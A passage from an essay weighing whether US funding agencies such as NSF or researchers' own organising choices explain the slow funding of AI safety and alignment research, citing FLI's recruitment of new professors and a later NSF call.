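Much of this argument assumes that the number of researchers was fixed, and the reply is strongest against that assumption. FLI found fourteen new American professors within a few months, on terms worse than NSF's. An agency with an $8 billion budget could have done the same in any year. The lack of known rejections proves little, since applicants rarely publish them.

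The main argument for blaming the agencies is that each time a funder advertised money for AI safety, enough good applicants came forward to spend it. American officials knew about the problem in 2016 but set money aside only for related topics. When an agency fixes a programme's budget in advance, its choice of subjects determines how much money each subject receives.

The argument for blaming researchers' own choices is that agencies seldom choose subjects without prompting from researchers. Researchers on fairness and disinformation had organised themselves before agencies created programmes for them, and alignment researchers had done little of this before 2020. When NSF finally issued a call, most of the awards went to control engineers, who could already have applied to its other programmes.
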